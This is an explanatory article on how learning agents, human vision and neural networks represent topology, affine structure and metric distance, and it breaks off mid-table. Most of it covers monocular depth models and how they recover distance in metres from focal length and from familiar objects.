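The researchers compared three ways of exploring, named after the order in which the motors (M) and the environment (E) change. In MEM, the environment moves between the two readings of each pair. In MM, it never moves. In MME, it stays still during each pair and moves afterwards. The researchers ran each type of exploration 50 times in each of two simulated worlds, collecting 150,000 pairs of readings per run.

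The discrete world is a borderless grid of 10 × 10 squares whose opposite edges join. Each square gives four sensor values, which vary smoothly across the grid, and the sensor can reach a 5 × 5 area around its base. Three motor values control the sensor, but the third has no effect. Equal changes in the other two do not move the sensor equal distances. Its position along one axis, for example, is 4∛m₁ − 2, so to visit five neighbouring squares in turn, m₁ must be 0, 0.016, 0.125, 0.42 and 1. The last step needs a motor change 37 times as large as the first, and a code that represents the squares as evenly spaced has to undo this distortion.

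In "Arm in a room", a three-segment arm moves a camera horizontally through a room containing 16 random objects. The camera always faces the same way and records 16 × 16 colour pixels. The network receives these as a list of 768 numbers, with no information about their positions in the image.

### What D_topo and D_metric measure

To score the codes, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz took N motor states spread regularly over the motor range and compared every pair, i and j. One score measures errors of topology:

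D_topo = (1/N²) Σ (|hᵢ − hⱼ| / h_max) exp(−50 |pᵢ − pⱼ| / p_max)

h_max is the largest distance between any two codes, and p_max is the largest distance between any two positions. The exponential gives close positions far more weight than distant ones, so the score is high when close positions have widely separated codes.

The other score, D_metric, measures errors of distance. It first finds the matrix A and shift b that bring the codes as near as possible to the true positions, giving fitted codes ĥ = Ah + b. It then compares distances:

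D_metric = (1/N²) Σ | |ĥᵢ − ĥⱼ| − |pᵢ − pⱼ| | / p_max

The results in Discrete world were as follows.

| Regime | When the surroundings moved | Prediction error | D_topo | D_metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEM | During each pair of readings | High | High | High |
| MM | Never | Low | Very low | Intermediate |
| MME | Between pairs | Low | Very low | Very low |

Topology emerged when the surroundings stayed still during each move, and metric regularity when they also shifted between moves. MM did better than MEM on D_metric because a code with the right topology already has some distances roughly right.

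In Discrete world, a very low D_topo score shows mainly that motor states for the same square share a code. The formula gives two motor states a weight of 1 if they reach the same square but only about 0.0001 if they reach adjacent squares, so the score depends very little on whether adjacent squares have adjacent codes. For MM, the evidence that they do comes largely from plots of individual runs.

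The Arm in a room experiment gave broadly the same results. MEM scored better than a random code should because the room has walls. A camera at the right-hand end of the arm's reach never sees the view from the far left of the room, so each motor state has its own typical range of readings. D_topo was higher in MM than in Discrete world, probably because distant parts of some rooms looked alike. Moving the room between pairs removed this confusion. Similar patterns appeared when the code had 25 numbers or the agent had six motors. The researchers didn't test how well the network predicted readings outside its training data.

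### Why the learned metric contains no metres

D_metric allows any affine fit because the metric invariant can't distinguish a set of positions from an affine copy of it. If every position p becomes Mp + c, where M is any invertible matrix, equal moves remain equal:

M(p₂ − p₁) = M(p₂′ − p₁′)

Affine transformations preserve ratios of distances only along parallel lines, as Todd and Petrov state. A footnote in the paper omits this restriction. Suppose a code triples sideways distances and leaves forward distances unchanged. Sideways steps of 10 and 20 centimetres become 30 and 60, so their ratio is still 1 to 2. But a sideways step of 10 centimetres and a forward step of 10 centimetres become 30 and 10, so two equal distances now have a ratio of 3 to 1. This code satisfies the metric invariant and has a D_metric of zero.

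The agent has therefore learned structure at the affine level of the ladder. It can compare the lengths of two sideways steps, but it can't compare a sideways step with a forward one or measure an angle. The researchers introduce units of length only when they fit A and b, using true positions that the agent never receives.

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz propose adding rotations of the sensor next. This could remove part of the ambiguity, because a quarter-turn of the room and the sensor would turn a sideways step into a forward one and show that the two are equally long. The overall scale would still be unknown. The code also represents only the sensor's position relative to its own base, and the researchers leave representing the positions of other objects, such as a car ahead, for later work.

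The experiment shows why single photographs are a poor source of spatial structure. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz compare MEM to typical machine-learning data, which a system receives without acting on its surroundings. Their agent did better when it had a record of its own movements and the scene stayed still long enough for it to link each movement to its effect.

### Chen's theory that vision registers topology first

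Psychologists have used the same hierarchy to explain human vision. In *The Relationship between Cognition and Computation*, Lin Chen (2025) argues that people perceive topological properties first, and that perceiving local geometry depends on this first step. In this theory, a perceived object keeps its topological structure over time, so bending an object should leave its identity intact, but opening a hole in it should make people see a new object. Chen also predicts that people notice topological differences most easily, followed by projective, affine and Euclidean ones.

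Kanbe's *On the generality of the topological theory of visual shape perception* describes an early test from 1982, in which Chen briefly showed people pairs of figures and asked whether they differed. People noticed the difference between a ring and a disc far more often than between a square or triangle and a disc. Rubin and Kanwisher objected in 1985 that the amount of light from the figures could explain the result. Chen replied that light had confounded their experiment by making some figures easier to see.

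Later experiments controlled the size of the change. Todd and Petrov describe one from 2014 in which people had to detect four kinds of change to a flat shape: a new hole, a curve in a straight edge, parallel edges that began to converge, and a different ratio of width to height. The researchers measured the smallest change of each kind that people could detect 75% of the time, using nine measures of shape difference. On every measure, the change in proportions had to be 10 to 30 times as large as the hole. The other two changes fell in between, and the curved edge was easier to detect than the converging ones.

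A 1998 experiment by Todd, Chen and Norman used three-dimensional wire figures made of four straight segments. People had to choose which of two figures matched a third. The wrong choice always had one segment turned by 40 degrees, but the turn had different consequences:

| What the turn changed | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Whether segments met (topological) | Nearly 100% | 1 second |
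| Whether three segments lay in one plane (affine) | 90% | 2 seconds |
| Only lengths and angles (Euclidean) | 80% | 3 seconds |

Kanbe tested whether the advantage extended to a large family of line drawings. Each figure joined some of the six corners of an invisible hexagon with straight lines. Kanbe used graph theory to classify the figures by which points were joined, regardless of where the points were. In each experiment, 10 to 16 participants saw two figures side by side and pressed a button for "same" or "different". The table covers only pairs that differed, and compares pairs with the same pattern of connections to pairs with different patterns.

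| Experiment | Same connections: time (ms) | Errors (%) | Different connections: time (ms) | Errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three lines, crossings allowed | 656 | 4.7 | 619 | 1.8 |
| 2. Three lines, no crossings | 701 | 5.6 | 654 | 2.4 |
| 3. As 2, without dots at the corners | 674 | 7.0 | 616 | 2.7 |
| 4. Five lines, no crossings | 711 | 7.3 | 662 | 2.7 |
| 5. As 2, with figures squashed to half their height | 725 | 5.3 | 661 | 2.3 |
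| 6. As 2, with equal total line length in each pair | 707 | 11.4 | 655 | 2.4 |

People were 37 to 64 milliseconds faster when the connections differed. In the earlier experiments, pairs with different connections also tended to differ more in total line length. Kanbe removed that difference in Experiment 6, and the advantage remained. People made many errors on pairs with the same connections in that experiment, but probably because many of those pairs were mirror images, which people often confuse.

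Graph theory also makes finer distinctions than topology in the five-line figures. A triangle beside a bent line of two segments has different connections from a square beside a single straight line, but the two figures are topologically equivalent because each consists of a loop and a separate line. Some of the pairs that Kanbe counted as topologically different in experiment 4 may therefore have been equivalent in Chen's sense.

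Kanbe concludes that people are sensitive to topology but doesn't accept that they perceive it directly. People might compare two figures one feature at a time and stop at the first difference, which they would usually reach sooner when the figures' connections differ. In simple figures, a local feature such as the number of loose ends can also reveal a difference in topology. Faster responses to topological differences therefore don't prove that people perceive the whole before the parts.

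Observers also have some metric information. In the wire-figure experiment, they were right 80% of the time when only lengths and angles differed, and guessing would have scored 50%. Green argues that vision represents several levels of the ladder at once, so someone can see a figure as a square, a parallelogram and a closed outline. A map of the distance and slope at every visible point would contain all three facts, but a system would need further calculation to extract them.

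### Topology in artificial networks

Properties that people notice most easily can be the hardest to compute. Chen cites a theorem by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about perceptrons, early networks that add up the outputs of many small detectors and compare the total with a threshold. Minsky and Papert measured a task's difficulty by how many pixels a single detector must take as input. If that number stays fixed as images grow, the only topological property a perceptron can use is the Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes.

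A disc has an Euler number of 1 − 0 = 1, and a disc beside a ring has 2 − 1 = 1. The two figures have the same Euler number but only the first is in one piece, so a perceptron of this kind can't decide whether a figure is connected.

Modern networks have many layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Chen maintains that topology remains difficult for them too, citing Minsky and Papert's argument that the number of units and the training time would grow enormously with the size of the input. This prediction concerns training and doesn't settle what a network could compute. A simple program can determine whether a figure is connected by starting at one of its pixels and spreading a label to neighbouring pixels in the figure until the label can spread no further, although this may take many steps.

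Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues, in *Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts*, tested five convolutional networks trained to name objects in ImageNet photographs. The test covers 43 concepts. For each concept, there are six pictures, five of which share a property, such as symmetry, that the sixth lacks. The researchers took a network's answer to be the picture whose features were, on average, least similar to those of the other five. Guessing would score 17%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven groups of concepts and for the whole test.

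| Network | Topology | Euclidean geometry | Metric properties | Geometrical transformations | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25 | 50 | 14 | 13 | 33 |
| VGG-19 | 50 | 38 | 14 | 13 | 31 |
| GoogLeNet | 25 | 63 | 43 | 13 | 38 |
| ResNet-18 | 25 | 75 | 29 | 13 | 40 |
| DenseNet | 25 | 50 | 29 | 13 | 29 |

All five networks beat chance on the whole test and four beat it on Euclidean geometry, but none differed significantly from chance on topology. The topology scores rise in steps of 25 points, which implies that section had only four questions. VGG-19's 50% would then be two correct answers, and random guessing would get at least two right about 13% of the time. The topology section is too small to show that these networks lack topological concepts.

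It doesn't test Chen's ranking either, because its groups don't match the levels in that ranking. For example, the "Euclidean geometry" group includes a question about intersecting lines, but whether lines meet is a topological property.

Upadhyay and colleagues compare ResNet-18's 40% with 90.7% for the Mundurucu, an Indigenous people of the Amazon, and 62.8% for Western children aged 3 to 6. The human figures match the share of concepts on which each group beat chance (39 and 27 out of 43), not the percentage of correct answers, so the comparison can't show how far the networks fall behind people.

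The five networks date from 2012 to 2017, so their scores are a poor guide to newer models. Making a network deeper didn't help, since the 152-layer ResNet scored 38%. In early results from the same researchers, a vision transformer scored 48% and DINOv2 scored 50% on the whole test, but the paper doesn't give their topology scores.

In ResNet-18, the odd picture stood out more clearly in later layers for most groups of concepts, but in earlier layers for geometrical transformations. Upadhyay and colleagues suspect that data augmentation is the cause, which rewards a network for ignoring some of the transformations these questions test. They didn't train a version without augmentation to check.

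## How models estimate distance in metres from images

A photograph records the direction of every visible point but not its distance. Under the pinhole relation Z = fH/h, calculating a car's distance Z from its height h in pixels requires both the focal length f and the car's true height H. Suppose the car is 30 pixels tall in the image. If f is 1,000 pixels and the car is really 1.5 metres tall, it is 1,000 × 1.5/30 = 50 metres away. If f is 2,000 pixels instead, the car is 100 metres away. If f is 1,000 pixels but the car is a half-size model, 0.75 metres tall, it is 25 metres away.

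*Metric3D* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the camera properties that might matter and found that focal length is the critical one. A larger sensor only fits more of the scene into the picture. Smaller pixels make no difference either, because halving their width doubles both the focal length f and the object's image height h in pixels, and the two changes cancel.

### Three causes of a doubled image

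Suppose the car's image grows from 30 pixels to 60. The table lists three possible causes and the correct estimates after each.

| Cause | Distance | Car's height | Focal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera moves to half the distance | Falls from 50 m to 25 m | Stays 1.5 m | Stays 1,000 pixels |
| The focal length doubles | Stays 50 m | Stays 1.5 m | Rises to 2,000 pixels |
| A car twice as large takes its place | Stays 50 m | Rises to 3 m | Stays 1,000 pixels |

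The image of a car can double in size because the camera has moved to half the distance, the lens has zoomed in, or a larger car has appeared. The distance estimate should halve in the first case (equivariance) and stay the same in the other two (invariance). A network with built-in scale equivariance can represent the doubling, but it must also identify which change occurred before it can update the distance.

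Zooming and approaching do leave slightly different pictures. A point at sideways position X and distance Z appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image. After a zoom by a factor s, it appears at

sfX/Z = fX/(Z/s)

*Zoom In, Scale Out* (Noor and Arifin, 2026) points out that the right-hand side describes the original camera photographing the same scene squashed along the line of sight by a factor s. After a twofold zoom, a car 4.5 metres long and 50 metres away looks like a car 25 metres away with the usual width and height but a length of only 2.25 metres. A model can detect the zoom only from proportions in depth, such as the usual length of a car or the right angles between walls. A flat wall facing the camera stays flat after squashing, so its picture contains no evidence of the zoom.

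### Training on mixed data

A model that has to work in any scene needs varied training images, but many varied collections lack distances in metres. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu et al., 2026) compares the common datasets. Lidar measures distance in metres with laser pulses, but it covers only about 5% of the pixels in KITTI, a set of driving scenes. Indoor depth cameras cover more pixels, but only at short range. Reconstructions of landmarks from internet photographs have a different unknown scale for each scene. For some other internet photographs, people marked only which of two points was nearer.

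Between the left and right images of a stereo pair, a point shifts by fB/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the baseline (the distance between the two cameras) and Z is the depth. This shift, called disparity, is proportional to inverse depth, 1/Z. If nobody recorded the baseline, the scale is unknown. If someone later moved one image sideways in editing, every disparity also has the same unknown offset.

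*Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019) deals with both problems by predicting inverse depth and using a loss that ignores its scale and offset. In one version of this loss, the program takes the inverse depths dᵢ in an image, subtracts their median m, and divides by their average distance from the median, a:

nᵢ = (dᵢ − m)/a

It normalises the network's output in the same way and then compares the two sets of values. The table shows a street with a car at 10 metres, a wall at 20 and a tree at 50.

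| | Car | Wall | Tree | Normalised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse depth in the street | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.875, 0, −1.125 |
| Output of a network | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1.875, 0, −1.125 |
| Inverse depth in a one-tenth model of the street | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.875, 0, −1.125 |

The loss for this network is zero whether the photograph shows the street or the scale model. Training therefore does not teach the network to distinguish them, and its output is, by design, not in metres. To convert the output to metres, a user needs two known distances, one for the scale and one for the offset.

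An earlier paper, *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (2014), introduced a loss that ignores only overall scale. Replacing the average log depth of each of its model's predictions with the true average reduced the error from 0.28 to 0.22, so about a fifth of the error came from overall scale.

The unknown offset causes a different problem by changing the shape of the scene. If we add 0.02 to each inverse depth in the street, the distances become 8.3, 14.3 and 25 metres. The tree was five times as far away as the car and is now three times as far. Flat surfaces stay flat, but the angles between them change, as they do under the projective transformations in the ladder of geometries. In *Metric3D v2*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024) give this distortion as one reason to predict metric depth instead. *Robust Geometry Preserving Depth Estimation Using Differentiable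 Rendering* (2023) reduces it by rendering the predicted scene from new viewpoints and penalising depth estimates that disagree between views.

Current metric models still use this kind of loss, but add others. *Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) applies it to all 19 training datasets and adds a metric loss only for those with distances in metres. The model can then learn the shapes of scenes from all the data and their scale from part of it.

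### Metric3D's canonical camera

A training set of metric distances from many cameras will contain photographs that look alike but have different labels. With the numbers above, a car 30 pixels tall is labelled "50 metres" in a photograph with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and "100 metres" in one with a focal length of 2,000. A network that receives only the pixels cannot predict both distances correctly.

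Metric3D removes the conflict by converting all the training data to one imaginary camera, called the canonical camera, with focal length f꜀. Its first method multiplies each distance label by f꜀/f. Substituting the pinhole relation gives

Z꜀ = (f꜀/f)Z = (f꜀/f)(fH/h) = f꜀H/h

The real focal length cancels, so the new label depends only on the car's true height and its height in the image. When the model is in use, the program multiplies the network's output by f/f꜀ to recover the distance.

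The second method resizes the image by a factor of f꜀/f and keeps the original label. Resizing changes the focal length in pixels by the same factor, so every image then has the focal length f꜀. The table shows both methods with f꜀ = 1,000.

| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Focal length | 1,000 pixels | 2,000 pixels |
| Car's height in the image | 30 pixels | 30 pixels |
| True distance | 50 m | 100 m |
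| **Changing the label** | | |
| Training label, Z × f꜀/f | 50 m | 50 m |
| Final estimate, output × f/f꜀ | 50 m | 100 m |
| **Resizing the image** | | |
| Car's height after resizing | 30 pixels | 15 pixels |
| Training label and final estimate | 50 m | 100 m |

Changing the labels removes the conflict by giving the two identical pictures the same label. Resizing also removes it, because the pictures with different labels are then no longer identical.

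This let Yin and colleagues train one model on 8 million images with recorded focal lengths, from 11 datasets and more than 10,000 cameras. In a demonstration, they photographed tables with two phones, read the focal lengths from the files, and obtained sizes close to the real ones. They also kept a version of the scale-and-shift-invariant loss, which they applied to 32 random crops of each image to improve local detail.

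The canonical camera removes the ambiguity from focal length f, but not from the object's real height H. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the half-size model car at 25 metres spans the same 30 pixels as a full-size car at 50 metres, so a network that recognises it as an ordinary car will place it at 50 metres.

*What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo et al., 2026) examines how 11 recent models use the focal length. Five of them use a canonical camera. Metric3D v2 multiplies its output by f/1,000, and the metric version of Depth Anything 3 multiplies by f/300. DepthVLM, which builds on a vision-language model, resizes the image instead. For the models that multiply, a focal length that is 10% too long makes every distance 10% too long.

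### Predicting the focal length

Many photographs come without a focal length, so some models estimate it from the picture. Depth Pro, an earlier model from Apple, predicts the field of view, the angle between the left and right edges of the picture. For an image W pixels wide, the focal length is then

f = W / (2 tan(FoV/2))

An image 2,000 pixels wide has a focal length of 1,000 pixels if its field of view is 90 degrees, and about 2,000 pixels if it is 53 degrees. A separate part of the network predicts a quantity C that does not depend on the focal length, and the program calculates inverse depth as C × W/f, where W is the image width and f is the focal length, both in pixels. If C is 0.01, the distance is 50 metres at a focal length of 1,000 pixels and 100 metres at 2,000.

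Depth Pro 2 uses the focal length stored in the image file if there is one. Otherwise, a small separate network estimates it. Hu and colleagues trained this network on Flickr photographs whose files record the focal length, so the training needed no distance measurements. On average across a set of benchmarks, the network's estimate was within 25% of the true focal length for 88.6% of images, compared with 71.7% for the original Depth Pro. A 25% error would still move the estimate for the car at 50 metres to 37.5 or 62.5 metres.

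### Camera rays and point maps

UniDepthV2 and UniK3D give the network the camera's geometry as an input. Each pixel corresponds to a ray, the direction from which its light arrived. For a pixel 500 pixels to the right of the image centre, the ray points along (500/f, 0, 1), where f is the focal length in pixels. This ray is about 27 degrees from the camera's line of sight when f is 1,000, and about 14 degrees when f is 2,000.

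The network receives these angles with the image features and predicts a distance along each ray. If it predicts 55.9 metres along the 27-degree ray, the depth, measured straight ahead, is about 50 metres. When the camera is unknown, another part of the network predicts the rays. UniK3D can also predict rays that don't follow the pinhole model, such as those of a fisheye lens. The focal length affects the predicted distance only through what the network has learned about rays, so, unlike in Metric3D, an error in focal length does not cause an exactly proportional error in distance.

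MoGe-2 and several later models first predict a point map, which gives each pixel a position (x, y, z) in space. The map is correct except for an unknown overall scale and an unknown offset t along the line of sight. The program finds the offset by requiring each point to project back onto its own pixel. For a pixel u places to the right of the centre, this means

u = fx/(z + t)

Take two points that are both 2 metres to the right of the camera's line of sight, one 10 metres away and the other 20. At a focal length of 1,000, they appear 200 and 100 pixels from the centre. Suppose the network's map is ten times too small and 0.5 units too close, so it places the points at (0.2, 0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0, 1.5). The two equations are

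200 = 0.2f/(0.5 + t) and 100 = 0.2f/(1.5 + t)

Dividing the first by the second gives 2 = (1.5 + t)/(0.5 + t), so t = 0.5 and f = 1,000. The corrected depths are 1 and 2, which have the right ratio. The real software finds the values of t and f that best fit all the points in a 64 × 64 grid.

The method needs points at different depths. If both points had the same z, the equations would fix only the ratio f/(z + t), so many focal lengths would fit. The zoomed picture of a flat wall has the same limit.

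The equations don't determine the scale, because multiplying every x, z and t by ten would leave each u unchanged. MoGe-2 therefore predicts a single scale factor from the whole image and multiplies all the depths by it. If the true values of x, z and t were ten times those in the equations, this factor would ideally be 10.

This design is appealing because relative geometry is easier to learn. *FoundationGeo* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 95.7% of MoGe-2's depths were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth after evaluators corrected the scale and offset. Without this correction, the figure was 76.8% on nearly the same datasets. Liu and colleagues found that the best scale varied across an image, so their own model predicts a separate scale for each pixel. In a test with about 5% of the training data, per-pixel scales raised accuracy from 66.8% to 68.0%, and a loss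 that trained the scales directly raised it to 69.7%.

| Route | Models | Role of the focal length | Source of the metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical camera, rescaled output | Metric3D v2, Depth Anything 3 (metric), Depth Pro | Multiplies the estimate | Network output and focal length together |
| Canonical camera, resized image | DepthVLM | Sets the size of the input image | Network output |
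| Rays as input | UniDepthV2, UniK3D | Determines the direction of each ray | Predicted distance along each ray |
| Point map | MoGe-2, MoGe-3, FoundationGeo | Helps to find the offset | Separately predicted scale |

### Testing the routes with digital zoom

Digital zoom crops a photograph and enlarges the crop to the original size. Apart from lost detail, the result is what a camera with a longer focal length would have recorded from the same place, so the correct distances stay the same. Noor and Arifin used this to test seven models on 800 images without needing any measured distances. They zoomed in by a factor s of up to 3 and fitted two exponents:

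estimated distance ∝ s^(−α) and estimated focal length ∝ s^β

A correct model has α = 0 and β = 1. A model that treats zooming in as moving closer has α = 1. The last column applies the fitted α to a car that the model estimates to be 50 metres away before a twofold zoom.

| Model | α | β | Estimate after zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 Small, pixels only | 0.95 | – | 26 m |
| ZoeDepth, pixels only | 0.61 | – | 33 m |
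| Depth Pro, predicts focal length | 0.31 | 0.65 | 40 m |
| MoGe-2 Small, solves for focal length | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39 m |
| UniDepthV2 Small, predicts rays | 0.34 | 0.45 | 40 m |
| Metric3D v2 Small, correct focal length | −0.07 | – | 52 m |
| Metric3D v2 Small, focal length from before the zoom | 0.93 | – | 26 m |

Metric3D v2 did well when given the correct focal length, but when given an outdated one it was as wrong as a model that ignores the camera. A focal length can easily be outdated, because a cropped photo may still have the original value in its file.

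Lost detail does not explain the errors, because blurring the images as much as a twofold zoom does, without enlarging anything, changed the estimated distances by at most 4.1%. In a test with a real zoom lens, Depth Anything V2 again placed enlarged scenes too close, with an α of 0.76, but Depth Pro was nearly correct, with an α of −0.08. Depth Pro's errors therefore depend on the scene, though the test covered only 50 scenes and one lens.

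For Depth Pro, the fault is in the focal-length estimate. When Noor and Arifin replaced it with the true value after each zoom, α fell from 0.31 to −0.03. They explain the low β as a result of training, which rewards cautious guesses. If the picture gives only weak evidence of the focal length, the guess with the smallest average squared error lies between that evidence and the average training camera. In their model,

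β = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of the log focal length among the training cameras and σ² is the variance of the error in the evidence. If the two are equal, β is 0.5, so doubling the true focal length raises the estimate by a factor of only 1.41.

Moving each estimate further from the average can undo the caution. This correction reduced Depth Pro's α to 0.04 and left its error on ordinary photographs almost unchanged. The same correction made another model, DA3-Nested, less accurate, because its evidence was weaker and the correction amplified the noise.

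Replacing an estimated focal length with the true one does not always improve distance estimates on ordinary photographs. It lowered MoGe-2's typical scale error from 24% to 16% but raised Depth Pro's from about 15% to 21%. Depth Pro's errors in focal length and depth seem to partly cancel, so correcting only the focal length leaves more of the depth error in the result.

Training on images from more varied cameras can also help. Liu and colleagues rendered 23,700 artificial images for FoundationGeo, once with a fixed focal length and once with many different ones, using the same scenes and camera paths. The varied set raised average accuracy from 79.5% to 80.8%, while the fixed set lowered it to 78.9%. On DIODE, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes whose focal lengths were rare in the original training data, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 69.7% with the varied set and to 63.9% with the fixed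 one.

### Several views without a known length

More photographs reveal more of a scene's shape, but photographs alone do not determine its size. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 0.5 metres sideways. A car 50 metres away shifts by 1,000 × 0.5/50 = 10 pixels in the image. If the camera had moved 1 metre and a car twice as large had been 100 metres away, the shift would also have been 10 pixels. Doubling both the whole scene and the camera's movements leaves every point in the same position in every photograph.

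Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relative Geometry*, describe how this affects networks that reconstruct a scene from several images in one pass, such as VGGT. Training usually normalises the size of both the predicted and the true scene before comparing them, so the network's output can have any scale, and that scale can vary with which images are used and their order. *FoundationVIO* (2026) reports that the scale also drifts between separate passes over a longer recording, so a robot could measure the same corridor as 2 units wide in one pass and 2.2 in the next.

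According to *Map-Det3D* (2026), MapAnything predicts a separate scale factor for each group of frames. Without measured camera positions or depths, this factor is a learned estimate, like MoGe-2's. *Empowering Feed-Forward Reconstruction Models with Metric Scale via Satellite Images* (2026) instead sets the scale by matching the reconstruction to a satellite image of the same place, which requires knowing roughly where the camera was.

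Supplying a measurement to a network does not ensure that the network uses it. Zhong and colleagues found that models given camera movements and depth readings in metres still tended to infer scale from the appearance of the scene. They therefore require a kind of equivariance:

φ(I, αt, αD) = α φ(I, t, D)

Here I is the set of images, t the measured camera movement, D the depth readings and φ the reconstruction. If the measurements double while the images stay the same, the reconstruction should double in size. During training, they multiply the measurements and the correct answer by the same random factor α and leave the images unchanged. Appearance then no longer predicts scale, so the network has to use the measurements. They also switch off the metric loss when a training example has neither a depth reading nor at least two known camera positions. They report that the method reduced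 the absolute error from 2.01 metres to 0.07 metres.

### Sources of absolute scale

One known length is enough to correct every distance in a scene, but only if the model has the relative geometry right. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a blank wall, which might be 1 metre away or 5. A single measurement would show which. The table lists common sources of this known length.

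| Source | How it gives metres | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | Distance = fH/h | The object has its usual size, and the focal length is right |
| Camera height | A point on the road lower in the image is closer | The road is flat, and the camera's height and tilt are known |
| Stereo baseline | Distance = fB/disparity | The cameras have not moved relative to each other, and the software matches the right points |
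| Lidar or radar | Travel time of a reflected signal | The signal returns from the right object, and the sensor is aligned with the camera |
| Wheel speed | Speed × time gives the camera's movement between frames | The wheels do not slip, their size is known, and the objects measured stay still |
| Defocus | Blur increases away from the distance in focus | The lens settings are known, and the surface has enough texture |

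Models that estimate distance from a single ordinary photograph have to rely on familiar objects and scenes. Ueda, Yagawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *DfD-GS* that knowing the camera reduces the ambiguity but does not remove the need for learned expectations about scale.

A model can calculate distance from the camera's height instead of the car's size, but the result is very sensitive to camera tilt. If the camera is 1.2 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point on the road 50 metres away appears 24 pixels below the horizon. An unnoticed tilt of 1 degree shifts the image by about 17 pixels, which changes the calculated distance to 29 or 183 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

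Stereo is also less precise at long range. With a baseline of 0.5 metres and the same focal length, a car at 50 metres has a disparity of 10 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the estimate to 45 or 56 metres. At 10 metres the disparity is 50 pixels, and the same error changes the estimate by only about 0.2 metres. Wheel speed can provide the baseline for a single moving camera. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 0.5 metres between frames taken 0.05 seconds apart. If the recorded wheel size is 2% too large, every estimated distance will be 2% too large.

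Lidar and radar measure distance directly, but not at every pixel. Liu and colleagues' survey of depth estimation describes lidar data as sparse and often noisy for distant or moving objects. The laser scanner used to collect the DIODE dataset returns no depth from very shiny surfaces.

Defocus works best close to the camera. DfD-GS uses two photographs from the same position, one sharp throughout and one focused on the nearest part of the scene. It models the radius of the blur as

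r = k |1/Z − 1/Z_f|

where Z_f is the distance in focus and k depends on the lens. Ueda and colleagues use the blur to set the scale of a depth map from Depth Anything 3 and then refine the details. On two datasets with artificial blur, the method was more accurate than models that use one image, and its scale changed less when the field of view changed. On a third, its average relative error was lower but its root-mean-square error in depth was higher.

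The formula also shows why defocus is of little use for estimating the distance to a faraway car. If the lens focuses at 1 metre and k is 10, the blur radius is 5 pixels at 2 metres, 9.8 pixels at 50 metres and 9.9 pixels at 100 metres. To tell a car at 50 metres from one at 100, the system would have to measure a difference of a tenth of a pixel.

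## How often distance estimates fail and why

Current depth models estimate distance in metres from the focal length and from familiar objects and scenes, and either cue can lead to errors. Jiang and colleagues counted how often this happens by testing 11 recent models on 4,406 photographs of everyday scenes. They gave all 11 models the camera's true intrinsics, most importantly the focal length. Seven of the models can also work without intrinsics, so the team tested those seven again without them, for a total of 18 evaluations.

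The photographs come from seven public collections with measured distances. KITTI and DDAD show roads; NYUv2, iBims-1 and HAMMER show indoor scenes; and ETH3D and DIODE contain both indoor and outdoor scenes.

### Counting failures photograph by photograph

The usual score for a depth model, δ₁, is the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. For a wall 20 metres away, any estimate between 16 and 25 metres counts as correct. Papers normally report the average δ₁ over a whole dataset, such as MoGe-3's 0.926 on KITTI and 0.927 on ETH3D, and this average can hide severe errors.

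Jiang and colleagues instead scored each photograph separately and counted it as a failure if δ₁ was below 0.5, meaning that fewer than half of its pixels were right. By this criterion, MoGe-3 fails on 0.3% of KITTI's photographs and 5.5% of ETH3D's.

The table gives failure rates for all 18 evaluations, with the seven collections weighted equally. The last column covers the runs with true intrinsics and shows how many photographs still fail after the best possible correction of the overall scale. MetricAnything has two versions, one built on a canonical camera and the other on a point map.

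| Model | Failures, intrinsics estimated (%) | Failures, true intrinsics (%) | Failures after scale correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoGe-3 | 23.8 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| MoGe-2 | 20.5 | 8.1 | 0.2 |
| Depth Anything 3 (metric) | – | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| MetricAnything, point map | 11.2 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| FoundationGeo | 15.4 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| UniK3D | 15.0 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| MetricAnything, canonical camera | – | 10.8 | 0.1 |
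| UniDepthV2 | 21.6 | 14.4 | 0.1 |
| DepthVLM | – | 20.4 | 2.7 |
| Metric3D v2 | – | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| Depth Pro | 44.0 | 31.4 | 0.4 |

Even the best model, given the true camera intrinsics, fails on 7.7% of photographs (95% interval 4.4% to 11.3%). With an interval this wide, the differences among the top models are too small to rank them.

For all but 13 of the photographs, at least one evaluation succeeded. This is of limited help to a user, who has no way of knowing which model will be right about a new photograph. Some of the successes may also be luck, where a model's usual error happened to suit the scene.

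The 7.7% figure depends heavily on the choice of collections. Failures could be far rarer for photographs like KITTI's and far more common for photographs of bare tables.

### Scale errors and structure errors

A scale error multiplies every distance in a photograph by the same wrong factor, while a structure error makes the relative distances wrong. To separate the two, Jiang and colleagues divided the true distance by the estimated one at each pixel and took the median of these ratios, s*. They then multiplied all the estimates by s* and recalculated δ₁.

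The table applies this to a street with a car, a wall and a tree, each covering a third of the pixels.

| | Car | Wall | Tree | δ₁ | s* | δ₁ after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 10 m | 20 m | 50 m | | | |
| Estimate with a scale error | 7 m | 14 m | 35 m | 0 | 1.43 | 1 |
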